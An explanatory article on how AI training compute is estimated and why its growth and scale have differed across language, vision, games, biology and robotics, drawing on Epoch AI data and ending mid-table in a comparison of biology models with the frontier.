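# Why training compute has grown at different rates in different areas of AI

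## What is training compute, and how is its growth compared between domains?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is one of the main inputs to AI progress, along with data and better algorithms, and is the easiest of the three to measure. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled a dataset of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every six months after it. The research organisation Epoch AI has since extended the dataset and estimates that training compute has grown 4.4x per year since 2010.

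That figure averages over models as different as speech recognisers, Go programs, protein sequence models and chatbots. In the records, models are grouped into domains by area of application. Compute has grown at different rates across these domains, and in some of them separate growth has stopped. To understand why, it helps to know what the figures measure and how growth rates are calculated from them.

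### Counting the operations

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. The totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, so 1e24 FLOP means 10^24 operations. FLOP per second is a different quantity that measures a chip's speed. Some papers use the petaflop-day, which is the work a machine does in one day at 1e15 operations per second, or 8.64e19 FLOP.

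Papers often leave the total out, and then someone has to estimate it. For most language models, and for many other models of the same design, a short formula is enough:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute. N is the number of parameters, which are the numbers in the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of a word in text, or an amino acid in a protein.

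Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model takes in a token and makes a prediction, using each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to do the same for the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations per parameter, bringing the total to 6 per parameter per token.

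xTrimoPGLM-100B makes an easy example. It is a protein language model, which learns from sequences of amino acids in the way a language model learns from text. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, give it 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 6e23. Their own figure is 6.2e23. D counts every token the model processes, repeats included. The training set held only about 200 billion amino acids, so the model went over it about five times on average.

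The other method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the run achieved, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. Meta published enough about its language model Llama 2-70B to apply both methods, and Epoch AI's *Records* gives the calculations. About 1.72 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed give 7.7e23 FLOP, while the formula gives 8.4e23 from 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. The database entry is 8.1e23. The two methods differ more for DNABERT, a model of DNA sequences, for which Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives 1.4e20 from the hardware and 8.1e19 from the formula. Even the entries that Epoch AI marks as confident may be off by a factor of three.

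The formula also has exceptions, which are more common in some domains than in others. Many image models of the 2010s were convolutional networks, which apply the same few parameters at many positions in a picture, so they perform far more than two operations per parameter. For these models, Epoch AI counts the connections in the network instead. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, only the parameters in that part count.

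### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Large models are usually trained in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden parts of a very large and broad body of data, such as the next word or a missing amino acid. Nobody has to label the data, because the hidden parts are the answers. During pretraining, xTrimoPGLM filled in single masked amino acids for the first 400 billion tokens and generated longer missing stretches for most of the remaining 600 billion.

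Pretraining produces a base model, which developers can then fine-tune by training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. To adapt xTrimoPGLM to tasks such as predicting how stable a protein is, Chen and colleagues froze its parameters and trained only added ones, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total. A developer who starts from someone else's base model can therefore benefit from a very large training run while using a small fraction of the compute.

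In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, such as a move in a game or a solution to a problem, and receives a score. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, without needing example answers to copy. In games this can be all of the training, as it was for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. In language models it comes after pretraining, and Epoch AI describes a mixture of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the typical way to train a model to reason. The model has to generate its own attempts, and each token requires a forward pass before any learning happens. Chips also run less efficiently during reinforcement learning. In its estimates of developers' spending, Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20 per cent of peak speed for reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining.

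### What more compute buys

Developers have been willing to pay for larger runs partly because they can predict the gain. The usual measure is the loss, a model's average prediction error, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually occur. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. In each case the loss fell along a curve of the same form, which in slightly simplified notation is

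L = L∞ + B·C^(−α)

A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. L is the loss that a model reaches with training compute C. L∞ is the irreducible error, which no amount of compute can remove because even a perfect model could not predict everything in the data. The rest, B·C^(−α), is the reducible error. The constant B sets its size, and the exponent α determines how fast it falls as compute grows.

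For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the fitted L∞ is 2.21 and α is 0.1. With one petaflop-day of compute, the reducible error is about 0.14 and the total loss is 2.35. Ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, which lowers the loss to 2.32. Halving the reducible error would take 2^(1/0.1), or 1,024, times the compute. This multiple depends strongly on α, and would be only 32 if α were 0.2.

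The prediction can hold for models much larger than those used to fit the curve. Chen and colleagues fitted a version without L∞ to protein models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters, and its prediction was close to the loss they later observed in their 100-billion-parameter model.

### Which models the records hold

Comparisons between domains lean heavily on one source, Epoch AI's database, which began as the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues. It lists 3,731 models and has a compute figure for 1,429 of them. Trend studies mostly use a subset, the notable models. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

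- it has more than 5,000 citations;
- its training cost more than $1 million, or more than 1 per cent of the costliest run to date if that is higher;
- it has more than a million monthly users;
- it was the best in existence at some task of real interest, normally as shown by a recognised benchmark;
- it has comparable historical significance, or Epoch AI's staff judge it equally notable on other grounds.

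The citation threshold has changed since September 2025, when Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave it as 1,000. Coverage is most thorough for language and vision models since 2018 and probably worse for specialised domains such as audio generation.

A list drawn up this way includes small models as well as the largest ones. Two systems on it from 2023 are Swift, which races drones and was trained with 5.3e16 FLOP, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which was trained with an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, about 400 million times as much. Some studies therefore cover only frontier models, which Epoch AI usually defines as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, though its guide to the database fields uses the top five.

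The database labels each model with the domains it is used in, and a model can have several labels. Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on scientific text and some biological data, is labelled language and biology. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which handles text, sound and pictures, is labelled multimodal, language, audio, speech and vision. These labels are reasonable descriptions, but they make the trend in a domain depend on which models an analyst counts. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser from 2022, took 4.2e21 FLOP to train, and GPT-4o took about 3.8e25. If GPT-4o counts as a speech model, compute in speech rose about 9,000-fold in under two years, but an analyst who counts only models built for speech alone will not find a comparable rise.

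Base models raise a similar difficulty, because Epoch AI adds the compute used to train a base model to the total for any model built on it. For example, it lists the robot-control model OpenVLA at 1.1e23 FLOP under robotics, vision and language. About three quarters of that compute was used to train Llama 2-7B, the language model inside OpenVLA, before any training for robot control.

The entries record the run that produced the final model but not the experiments and failed attempts before it. They therefore leave out most of the spending on R&D compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

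### From compute to a growth rate

If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and a chart of the logarithm against time shows a straight line. Analysts therefore plot each model by its publication date and the logarithm of its compute, and fit the line

log₁₀ C = a + g·t

where t is time in years and a is the height of the line at the starting date. The slope g is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The annual factor is 10^g, and the doubling time in months is about 3.6 divided by g. A slope of 0.7 is therefore growth of about 5x per year, or a doubling in about five months.

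| Orders of magnitude per year | Annual factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6x | 18 months |
| 0.4 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| 0.6 | 4x | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 5x | 5.2 months |
| 1.0 | 10x | 3.6 months |

Rounding can mislead when growth is measured in orders of magnitude per year. For 2010 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.7, which implies growth of about 5x per year. They also report a doubling time of 5.6 months, which works out to 0.645 orders of magnitude, or 4.4x, per year. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than three. The difference between 4x and 10x per year compounds to a factor of about 100 in five years.

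The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are included. For 428 notable models since 2010, Epoch AI obtains 4.7x per year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. Publication date accounts for only about 60 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The models from November 2023, for example, include Inflection-2, a language model trained with 1.0e25 FLOP, and MultiBand Diffusion, an audio model trained with 2.6e19 FLOP. In a domain with few models, this much variation can obscure the trend. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* drops the smallest 20, 30 or 40 per cent of each year's models before fitting a trend, because a single line described the full set poorly. It reports growth of 8.7x to 10.4x per year, depending on the share dropped.

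On that measure, biology was among the fastest-growing domains in AI. Yet xTrimoPGLM, which used far more compute than the other biological models in that study, was only at about the scale of GPT-3, a language model three years older. Training compute for language models had been growing at a similar rate, around 10x per year, but GPT-4 had used about 34 times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM and was released less than four months before it. A domain's growth rate and its level of compute may have different causes, so explaining why compute has grown faster in some domains than in others may not explain why the levels are so far apart. A late start might make growth fast for a few years without determining the level compute eventually reaches, and a small market might keep budgets low every year without slowing their growth.

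## How much has growth differed, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trends for vision, language and games from 2009 to 2022. They combined the other domains, including speech, robotics, driving and recommender systems, into a mixed group because each had fewer than ten systems in their dataset. Compute grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude per year (about 4x) in vision, 0.7 (5x) in language, 0.8 (6x) in games and 0.5 (3x) in the mixed group. Even a gap of 0.1 orders of magnitude per year, the smallest here, would matter if it were real, because it compounds to a factor of ten in a decade.

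The dataset had only 25 vision models, 36 language models, 13 game-playing systems and 19 others. To test how much the slopes depended on which models were included, Sevilla and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from the dataset, in which some models appeared several times and others not at all. They also multiplied each compute figure by a random number between a half and two, to allow for errors in the estimates, and refitted the line each time. The middle 95 per cent of slopes ran from 0.5 to 0.7 for vision, from 0.6 to 1.0 for language and from 0.4 to 0.6 for the mixed group. The vision interval overlaps the other two, and chance could easily account for the gap between vision and language. The intervals for language and the mixed group meet only at 0.6, so a real difference between those two is more likely.

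For games the interval runs from 0.0 to 1.1, or from no growth to about 13x per year. In some of the random samples, compute fell over time. Sevilla and colleagues could not find a consistent trend in games. They suggested that the data might be too sparse, that different games might be separate domains with their own scaling laws, or that developers had not pushed forward in games as systematically as in other areas.

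### Later estimates for language, biology and robotics

Larger datasets showed a clearer difference. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models had grown 9.5x per year since June 2017, with a 90 per cent interval of 7.4x to 12.2x. Compute for notable models of all kinds had grown 4.1x per year since 2010 (3.7x to 4.6x). In its study of biological sequence models, Epoch AI gave a rate of around 4x per year for vision models. Among the largest language models, growth slowed to 5.0x per year (3.1x to 7.3x) around mid-2020.

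The newest estimate is close to that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the five largest language models at any given time has grown 5x per year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. It gives no separate rates for vision, speech, games or biology, so comparisons with those domains still rely on older estimates.

In biology, the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the period measured. The rate of 8x to 10x per year came from fitting a single line to models published between 2018 and 2023. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov expanded Epoch AI's biology dataset to more than 360 models and found that growth was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed.

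Epoch AI then measured the slowdown separately for protein language models, such as xTrimoPGLM, and specialised models, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The largest protein language models used about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised ones, so a single trend might have combined two different growth patterns. For each kind, Epoch AI kept only models that were among the four largest when they came out. It then tried every possible month as a breakpoint, fitting one slope before it and another after, and chose the month with the best fit.

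For protein language models, the best breakpoint was May 2021, and growth after it was 3.7x per year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0x to 6.0x. For specialised models, it was May 2022, and growth after it was 2.2x per year (1.1x to 7.4x). These rates are based on very few models, as there are only 18 protein language models and 17 specialised ones even when those from before the break are included.

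The estimated growth rates also change with the cut-off for including models. When Epoch AI kept only models that set a new record, the later rates were 4.0x for protein language models and 2.3x for specialised ones. When it kept the ten largest, the order reversed, with 2.7x (0.7x to 8.3x) for protein language models and 4.3x (0.3x to 22x) for specialised ones. The break in the trend is also uncertain. A line with a break fitted better than a straight one on a score that penalises added complexity, but when Epoch AI repeated the comparison on random samples of the models, the 90 per cent interval for the improvement included zero for both kinds.

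With so few models, the estimated growth rate also depends on which release dates are used. AlphaFold 2 took 3.0e21 FLOP to train, and AlphaFold 3, published in May 2024, took 4.1e22. In its list of notable models, Epoch AI dates AlphaFold 2 to November 2020, when DeepMind announced its results. That date implies growth of 2.1x per year between the two models. In its study of biological sequence models, Epoch AI uses July 2021 instead, which implies 2.5x per year.

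Manipulation, in which robots handle objects, is the only area of robotics with a separate trend. Epoch AI estimated compute for 26 models tested on real robots and fitted a line to the 14 that were among the five largest when they appeared. The line rises from 2.7e19 FLOP at the start of 2018 to 2.3e24 in August 2025, or about 4.5x per year.

| Models | Period | Number in fit | Growth per year | Interval | Source |
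|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 2009–2022 | 25 | 4x | 3x–5x | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Language | 2009–2022 | 36 | 5x | 4x–10x | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Games | 2009–2022 | 13 | 6x | 1x–13x | Sevilla and colleagues |
| All other domains | 2009–2022 | 19 | 3x | 2.5x–4x | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | not given | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x | Epoch AI |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | not given | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x | Epoch AI |
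| Five largest language models | since 2020 | not given | 5x | not given | Epoch AI |
| Biological sequence models | 2018–2023 | 46 before filtering | 8.7x–10.4x | not given | Epoch AI |
| Four largest protein language models | since May 2021 | 18 in whole series | 3.7x | 2.0x–6.0x | Epoch AI |
| Four largest specialised protein models | since May 2022 | 17 in whole series | 2.2x | 1.1x–7.4x | Epoch AI |
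| Five largest robot manipulation models | 2018–2025 | 14 | 4.5x | not given | Epoch AI |

The intervals from Sevilla and colleagues are 95 per cent intervals, and those from Epoch AI are 90 per cent intervals. The rates in the first four rows were converted from rounded slopes.

### Levels of compute

Domains differ much more in their levels of compute than in their growth rates. The next table shows the largest model by training compute in each domain on Epoch AI's list of 428 notable models, which runs to September 2025. It includes only models with a single domain label, so that a general model such as GPT-4o does not appear under speech. The second-to-last column compares each model with the largest model of any kind on the list when it was released. The last column compares it with the largest in 2025, xAI's Grok 4, at 5.0e26 FLOP.

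| Domain | Largest single-domain model | Released | FLOP | Largest of any kind at the time, as a multiple | Grok 4, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 1.3 | 13 |
| Biology | ESM3 | June 2024 | 1.1e24 | 45 | 450 |
| Image generation | Parti | June 2022 | 5.1e23 | 5 | 980 |
| Vision | ViT-22B | February 2023 | 1.9e23 | 14 | 2,600 |
| Games | AlphaStar | October 2019 | 1.1e23 | 1 | 4,500 |
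| Robotics | RDT-1B | October 2024 | 4.1e22 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Earth science | Pangu-Weather | July 2023 | 4.0e22 | 530 | 12,500 |
| Speech | ContextNet + Noisy Student | January 2020 | 8.2e21 | 13 | 61,000 |

Slower growth could produce some of these gaps. In ten years, a domain that grows 4x per year falls behind one that grows 5x by a factor of about nine. The present gap in games, however, exists because growth there stopped, which a fitted growth rate does not capture. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was the largest model of any kind on the list when it came out in 2019. No later game-playing model on the list is larger, while the largest general models have kept growing.

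Pangu-Weather used more training compute than any other model in Earth science, but when Huawei released it, GPT-4 had already used about 530 times as much. In biology, ESM3 used more than any earlier model, but Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had released half a year before, used 45 times as much.

Part of the gap in vision comes from how models are classified. Developers now build image understanding into general models, which a table of single-domain models excludes. The table shows only how large separate vision models have become, and the models that handle most image tasks may be far larger.

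### Missing models and uncertain estimates

Epoch AI has data on 1,801 language models since 2018 but only 536 vision models, and these are the two domains it covers best. In biology, it searched the literature systematically only from 2020 and included earlier models only if they were already well known. It still thinks missing models are unlikely to explain the biology slowdown, because a model with an unusually large training run tends to attract attention.

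The main problem for commercial models is secrecy. The list of notable models has no compute figure for any general Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) or any Claude model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has also published results for three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI left Google's Gemini Robotics out of its robotics trend because it could not estimate the compute closely enough.

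Even where a figure exists, it may be a rough guess. Epoch AI grades its estimates as confident, likely or speculative. It expects 90 per cent of the true values to lie within a factor of 10 of the estimate for likely entries and within a factor of 31 for speculative ones. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP, is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The true value could therefore be anywhere from about 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors of only a factor of two, so their intervals are probably too narrow for models like this.

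Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some models from their benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question. The method works only if that model used its compute about as efficiently as the models the curve was fitted to. If its developer had better algorithms or data, the estimate will be too high.

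Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, as 机器之心 reported. According to McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, and many took far less. The 1e26 limit includes training after pretraining, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, also on LessWrong, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more, because McCandlish's claim covers only "most" models. Nesov had guessed that pretraining the Opus 4 models took 3e26 FLOP, and in response worked out what a figure four times lower would imply.

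McCandlish's statement is consistent with Epoch AI's entries for Claude models, which are all below 1e26 FLOP. The largest is Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.3e25. That entry also fits an earlier statement from Anthropic, which Willison (2025) quoted, that the model would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The entry could still be too high, but neither statement shows by how much.

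The effect of an error on a growth rate depends on whether the error changes over time. If every estimate in a series were three times too high, the slope would stay the same. But if the estimates for the largest language models were right in 2020 and became steadily more inflated until they were three times too high in 2025, the true slope would be about 0.1 orders of magnitude per year lower than the fitted one. Fitted growth of 5x per year would really be 4x. Growth in language would still be fast, but an error of that size would be enough to erase or reverse a small difference between two domains.

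### Simulated games and borrowed models

Some of the largest disagreements come from what analysts count as training. AlphaGo Zero is the most extreme case. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a program almost three years older. That implies about 2e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, about 300 times the 6.5e20 that Epoch AI now lists.

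A change in which compute Epoch AI counts probably explains the revision, though its *Changelog* has no entry on it. In 2024 Epoch AI noted that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to generate its training data. Epoch AI's robotics analysis excludes compute used to run simulations or generate training data, which it says is consistent with how it treats frontier models.

The numbers in DeepMind's 2017 paper support this explanation. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero had about 47 million parameters, nearly all of them in convolutional layers that apply each parameter at all 361 points of the Go board. A forward pass on one board position therefore takes about

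2 × 4.7 × 10^7 × 361 ≈ 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP,

and learning from that position takes three times as much, or about 1.0 × 10^11. DeepMind updated the network 3.1 million times, using 2,048 positions each time, so the learning took

3.1 × 10^6 × 2,048 × 1.0 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

This is the figure now on the list. The program produced the positions by playing 29 million games against itself, running about 1,600 simulations to choose each move. If a game lasted 200 moves and each simulation took one forward pass, the play alone took about 3e23 FLOP, which is close to the older estimate.

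The choice between these counts also affects estimates of growth. When Epoch AI fitted the trend for frontier models in 2024, it excluded AlphaGo Zero and the related program AlphaGo Master as outliers and found growth of 4.2x per year after 2018. Including them lowered the best fit to 3.3x per year because they raised the starting point so much. Epoch AI also excluded both from a later comparison of Chinese models with others. At its current estimate, AlphaGo Zero would hardly stand out, since it used about a tenth of the training compute of GNMT, Google's translation system from the year before.

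The lower figure better measures the computation used to adjust the network. The higher figure is more useful for explaining why developers spent more in some domains than in others, because DeepMind had to pay for the simulated games as well. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. It is unclear whether Epoch AI has recounted every other game-playing model in the same way, so comparisons between these models remain doubtful.

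In robotics the uncertainty comes from base models, whose compute Epoch AI includes in its totals. If a model's parameters affect what the robot does, Epoch AI counts all the compute ever used to train those parameters. The total for RT-2, a robot-control model from Google DeepMind, therefore includes the compute used to train the vision-language model PaLI-X and the models it was built from, the vision model ViT-22B and a language model.

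This rule can make two similar projects look very different. Octo-Base, a robot-control model, came out less than a month before OpenVLA in 2024, and Stanford and Berkeley worked on both. Epoch AI lists Octo-Base at 5.8e20 FLOP, about 190 times less than OpenVLA's 1.1e23. Without Llama 2-7B's training compute, OpenVLA's total would fall to about 2.6e22, which is an upper limit on the compute used to train it for robot control. The difference in robot training is therefore at most about 45-fold.

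PaLM-SayCan, a Google system from 2022, is a more extreme example. It used the language model PaLM to choose among a robot's skills, without training PaLM further. Epoch AI lists it at 2.5e24 FLOP, the same as PaLM itself and more than any later manipulation model in its analysis.

By this way of counting, the largest manipulation models in 2025 used about 100 times less training compute than frontier models in other domains. Epoch AI separated out the robot-specific training for ten models, and the largest amount was about 1e23 FLOP, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5. Counting only robot-specific training would make the gap more than 2,000-fold.

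The growth rate may change as well. In 2019, OpenAI used 8.6e20 FLOP to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The hand learned in simulation and did not build on a language model. Between that model and GR00T-N1.5's robot-specific training in 2025, compute grew about 2.3x per year, roughly half the rate of the fitted line. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that much of the measured growth in robotics came from language and vision training.

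### Which differences survive

Errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain the fast growth in training compute for language models in the years after 2017. Growth of 9.5x per year in language and 4x in vision would open a gap of about 400-fold between mid-2017 and mid-2024. To produce that gap, errors would have to grow in one direction, across many models, by far more than the factor of 31 that Epoch AI allows for its least certain entries. Training compute for biology models also grew quickly at first, since even the lowest estimate for 2018 to 2023 is about twice the rate for vision. It probably slowed after that, but the evidence for an exact date is weak.

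For more recent years, the data do not establish that the rates differ. The 5x per year for the largest language models lies inside the intervals for both protein language models and specialised protein models, and the 4.5x for robotics is close to 5x. The true rates could still be far apart, because a sample of 17 models is too small to rule out that compute for specialised protein models grew 2.2x per year while compute for language models grew 5x. At those rates, the gap between them would widen about 12-fold in three years.

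Most of the differences in the amount of compute are more certain. Grok 4 took hundreds to tens of thousands of times as much compute as the largest single-domain models outside language, and no plausible error in the estimates would close gaps of that size. Smaller gaps are less certain. Parti used a fifth as much compute as the largest model of its day, a difference within the error that Epoch AI allows for many entries. The gap in robotics is large whether or not the robot's total includes the compute used to train a borrowed language model, but its size depends on that choice.

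## Did some domains grow faster because they started further behind?

Training compute grew unusually fast in language after 2017 and in biology before about 2021, and growth in both domains later seems to have slowed. One explanation is that both started far behind. At any time, the chips that exist and the amount developers will spend on one run limit training compute. A domain far below that limit can increase its compute quickly because the chips it needs are already on the market. Once it reaches the limit, its compute can grow only as fast as the limit rises.

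Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why training compute is easier to increase from a low starting point. In 2025 a developer could rent a thousand H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, within days. Running at 30 per cent of peak speed, they perform roughly 1e24 FLOP in two months. A developer who needs tens of thousands of chips usually has to buy them, which takes about half a year. Hundreds of thousands of chips may require a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build, and the largest projects would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait.

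How long catching up takes depends on the gap and on the two growth rates. If a domain is G times below the frontier and grows by a factor g per year while the frontier grows by f, the gap closes after

t = ln G / ln(g/f) years.

For a domain that starts 100-fold below and grows 9.5x per year, the rate for notable language models, against 4.2x for the frontier,

t = ln 100 / ln(9.5/4.2) = 4.61 / 0.82 ≈ 5.6 years.

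By then the frontier has grown about 3,300-fold and the domain about 330,000-fold. The domain then has to slow to 4.2x per year, even if its developers are as keen to scale as before. Its average over ten years would be 6.7x per year, though it never grew at that rate. The catch-up time is sensitive to the growth rates used, and could be anywhere from under four years to about eleven with rates at the ends of their 90 per cent intervals.

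### The break in language models

Epoch AI tested this account in 2024 on language models that were among the ten largest when they appeared. A single straight line through them gives growth of about 10x per year from June 2017 to May 2024. A line that bends once did better in 98 per cent of random resamples of the data. The best date for the bend was June 2020 (90 per cent interval: April 2019 to December 2021), just after OpenAI released GPT-3. Growth after the bend was about 5x per year, close to the rate for the largest models of all kinds.

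OpenAI's models show this catch-up. GPT-1, released in June 2018, used 1.8e19 FLOP of training compute according to Epoch AI's list, about 480 times less than the largest model at the time, an image classifier called ResNeXt-101. Eight months later, the gap between GPT-2 and ResNeXt-101 was less than fivefold. GPT-3, released in May 2020, was then the largest model of any kind at 3.1e23 FLOP, about 17,000 times as much as GPT-1. Another two years of growth at that pace would have required about 5e27 FLOP by mid-2022, ten times what Grok 4 used in 2025.

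The statistical evidence for a slowdown is less clear than the 98 per cent suggests. A line that breaks off in June 2020 and restarts at a different level and slope fits about as well as one that bends, and it puts later growth at 6.7x per year. Epoch AI calls its conclusion tentative and says that growth of up to 7x would also fit the data. Among all notable language models, large and small, it found no reliable break. This is consistent with the catch-up account, since most of those models were never near the ceiling.

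Language also already had a very large model when Epoch AI's language trend starts in June 2017. GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, took 6.6e21 FLOP, more than any earlier model on the list in any domain. In June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that nearly all large language models now use. Their transformer took 7.4e18 FLOP, about 900 times less than GNMT. So language as a whole did not quite start behind. Developers first tried a new way of building language models at small scale, then scaled it up to the size that older methods had already reached.

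After 2020, comparing growth at the frontier with growth in the largest language models no longer tests whether language grew faster because it started further behind. Every model that has set a new compute record since GPT-3 is a language model or a general model that handles language, so the two groups are now nearly the same and were bound to grow at similar rates.

### The slowdown at the frontier around 2018

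Compute growth also slowed for the largest models of all kinds. Epoch AI puts the break around the start of 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019, and estimates subsequent growth at 4.2x per year (3.6x to 4.9x). It applies a version of the catch-up account to the whole field, attributing the earlier, faster growth to a "compute overhang". Until about 2018, machine learning experiments used little of the computing power available. When developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could quickly scale up training on small clusters of chips. Beyond roughly 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed.

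Epoch AI says it is not confident in this explanation and lacks the information to tell what caused the slowdown. There is good evidence that the trend changed, since a straight line was the worse model in every resample. The date of the change and the growth rate after it are less certain. For example, allowing the line to jump gives a later rate of 4.8x per year instead of 4.2x.

The record holders on the current list only partly fit the story. From September 2016 to September 2019 the record rose only from 6.6e21 to 8.7e21 FLOP, as one would expect if 1e22 was hard to pass. Then it rose 36-fold in about eight months, while hardware improved far less. Developers had probably been able to train larger models for a while but had lacked either the methods or the confidence to pay for them.

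### What raises the ceiling

Frontier training compute has grown since 2018 because developers use more chips, run them for longer and buy better ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | about 33% |
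| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | about 27% |

Because the three factors multiply, each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of the three logarithms. For the number of chips, this is ln 1.69 divided by 1.29, or 0.52/1.29, which is about 40 per cent. The product of the three rates is 3.6x, below the 4.2x for training compute itself, because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x per year.

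Another dataset gives a similar result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5x per year, because they used more and better chips. Multiplying this by 1.53x per year for longer training runs gives 3.9x per year.

Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in compute. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who plans a very long run would do better to start later and finish sooner. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the largest language models will reach that limit around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). If run length stopped growing and the other two rates in the table stayed the same, frontier training compute would grow by only 2.4x per year. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, and there are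 signs that the hardware would allow it. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x per year.

The ceiling has risen mostly because developers spend more. In episode 37 of the podcast AXRP, Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla said that a given sum buys about 35 per cent more computing each year, which accounts for only about a fifth of growth of 4x per year. Sevilla suggested that developers raise their budgets in steps because a very large run can fail, and because they learn from each step which techniques still work at the next size. If so, developers in a domain that comes later have a further advantage, because they can borrow techniques that others have already tested at scale.

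The leading AI companies are now catching up too, but the world's supply of AI chips limits how long they can do so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips, weighted by performance, at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about 4x per year and the world's about 3x. If both companies started with a combined 20 per cent and kept growing 4x per year, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the world's supply.

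### Biology slowed without catching up

If biology had slowed for the same reason as language, its largest models should have been near the ceiling when growth fell, and should have kept up with it afterwards. The largest biology model on Epoch AI's list can be compared with the largest model of any kind at several dates:

| Date | Largest biology model | FLOP | Largest of any kind | FLOP | Gap |
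|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | AlphaFold | 1.0e20 | AlphaStar | 1.1e23 | 1,100-fold |
| December 2020 | ESM1b | 5.1e21 | GPT-3 | 3.1e23 | 61-fold |
| May 2021 | ProtBERT-BFD | 3.9e22 | GPT-3 | 3.1e23 | 8-fold |
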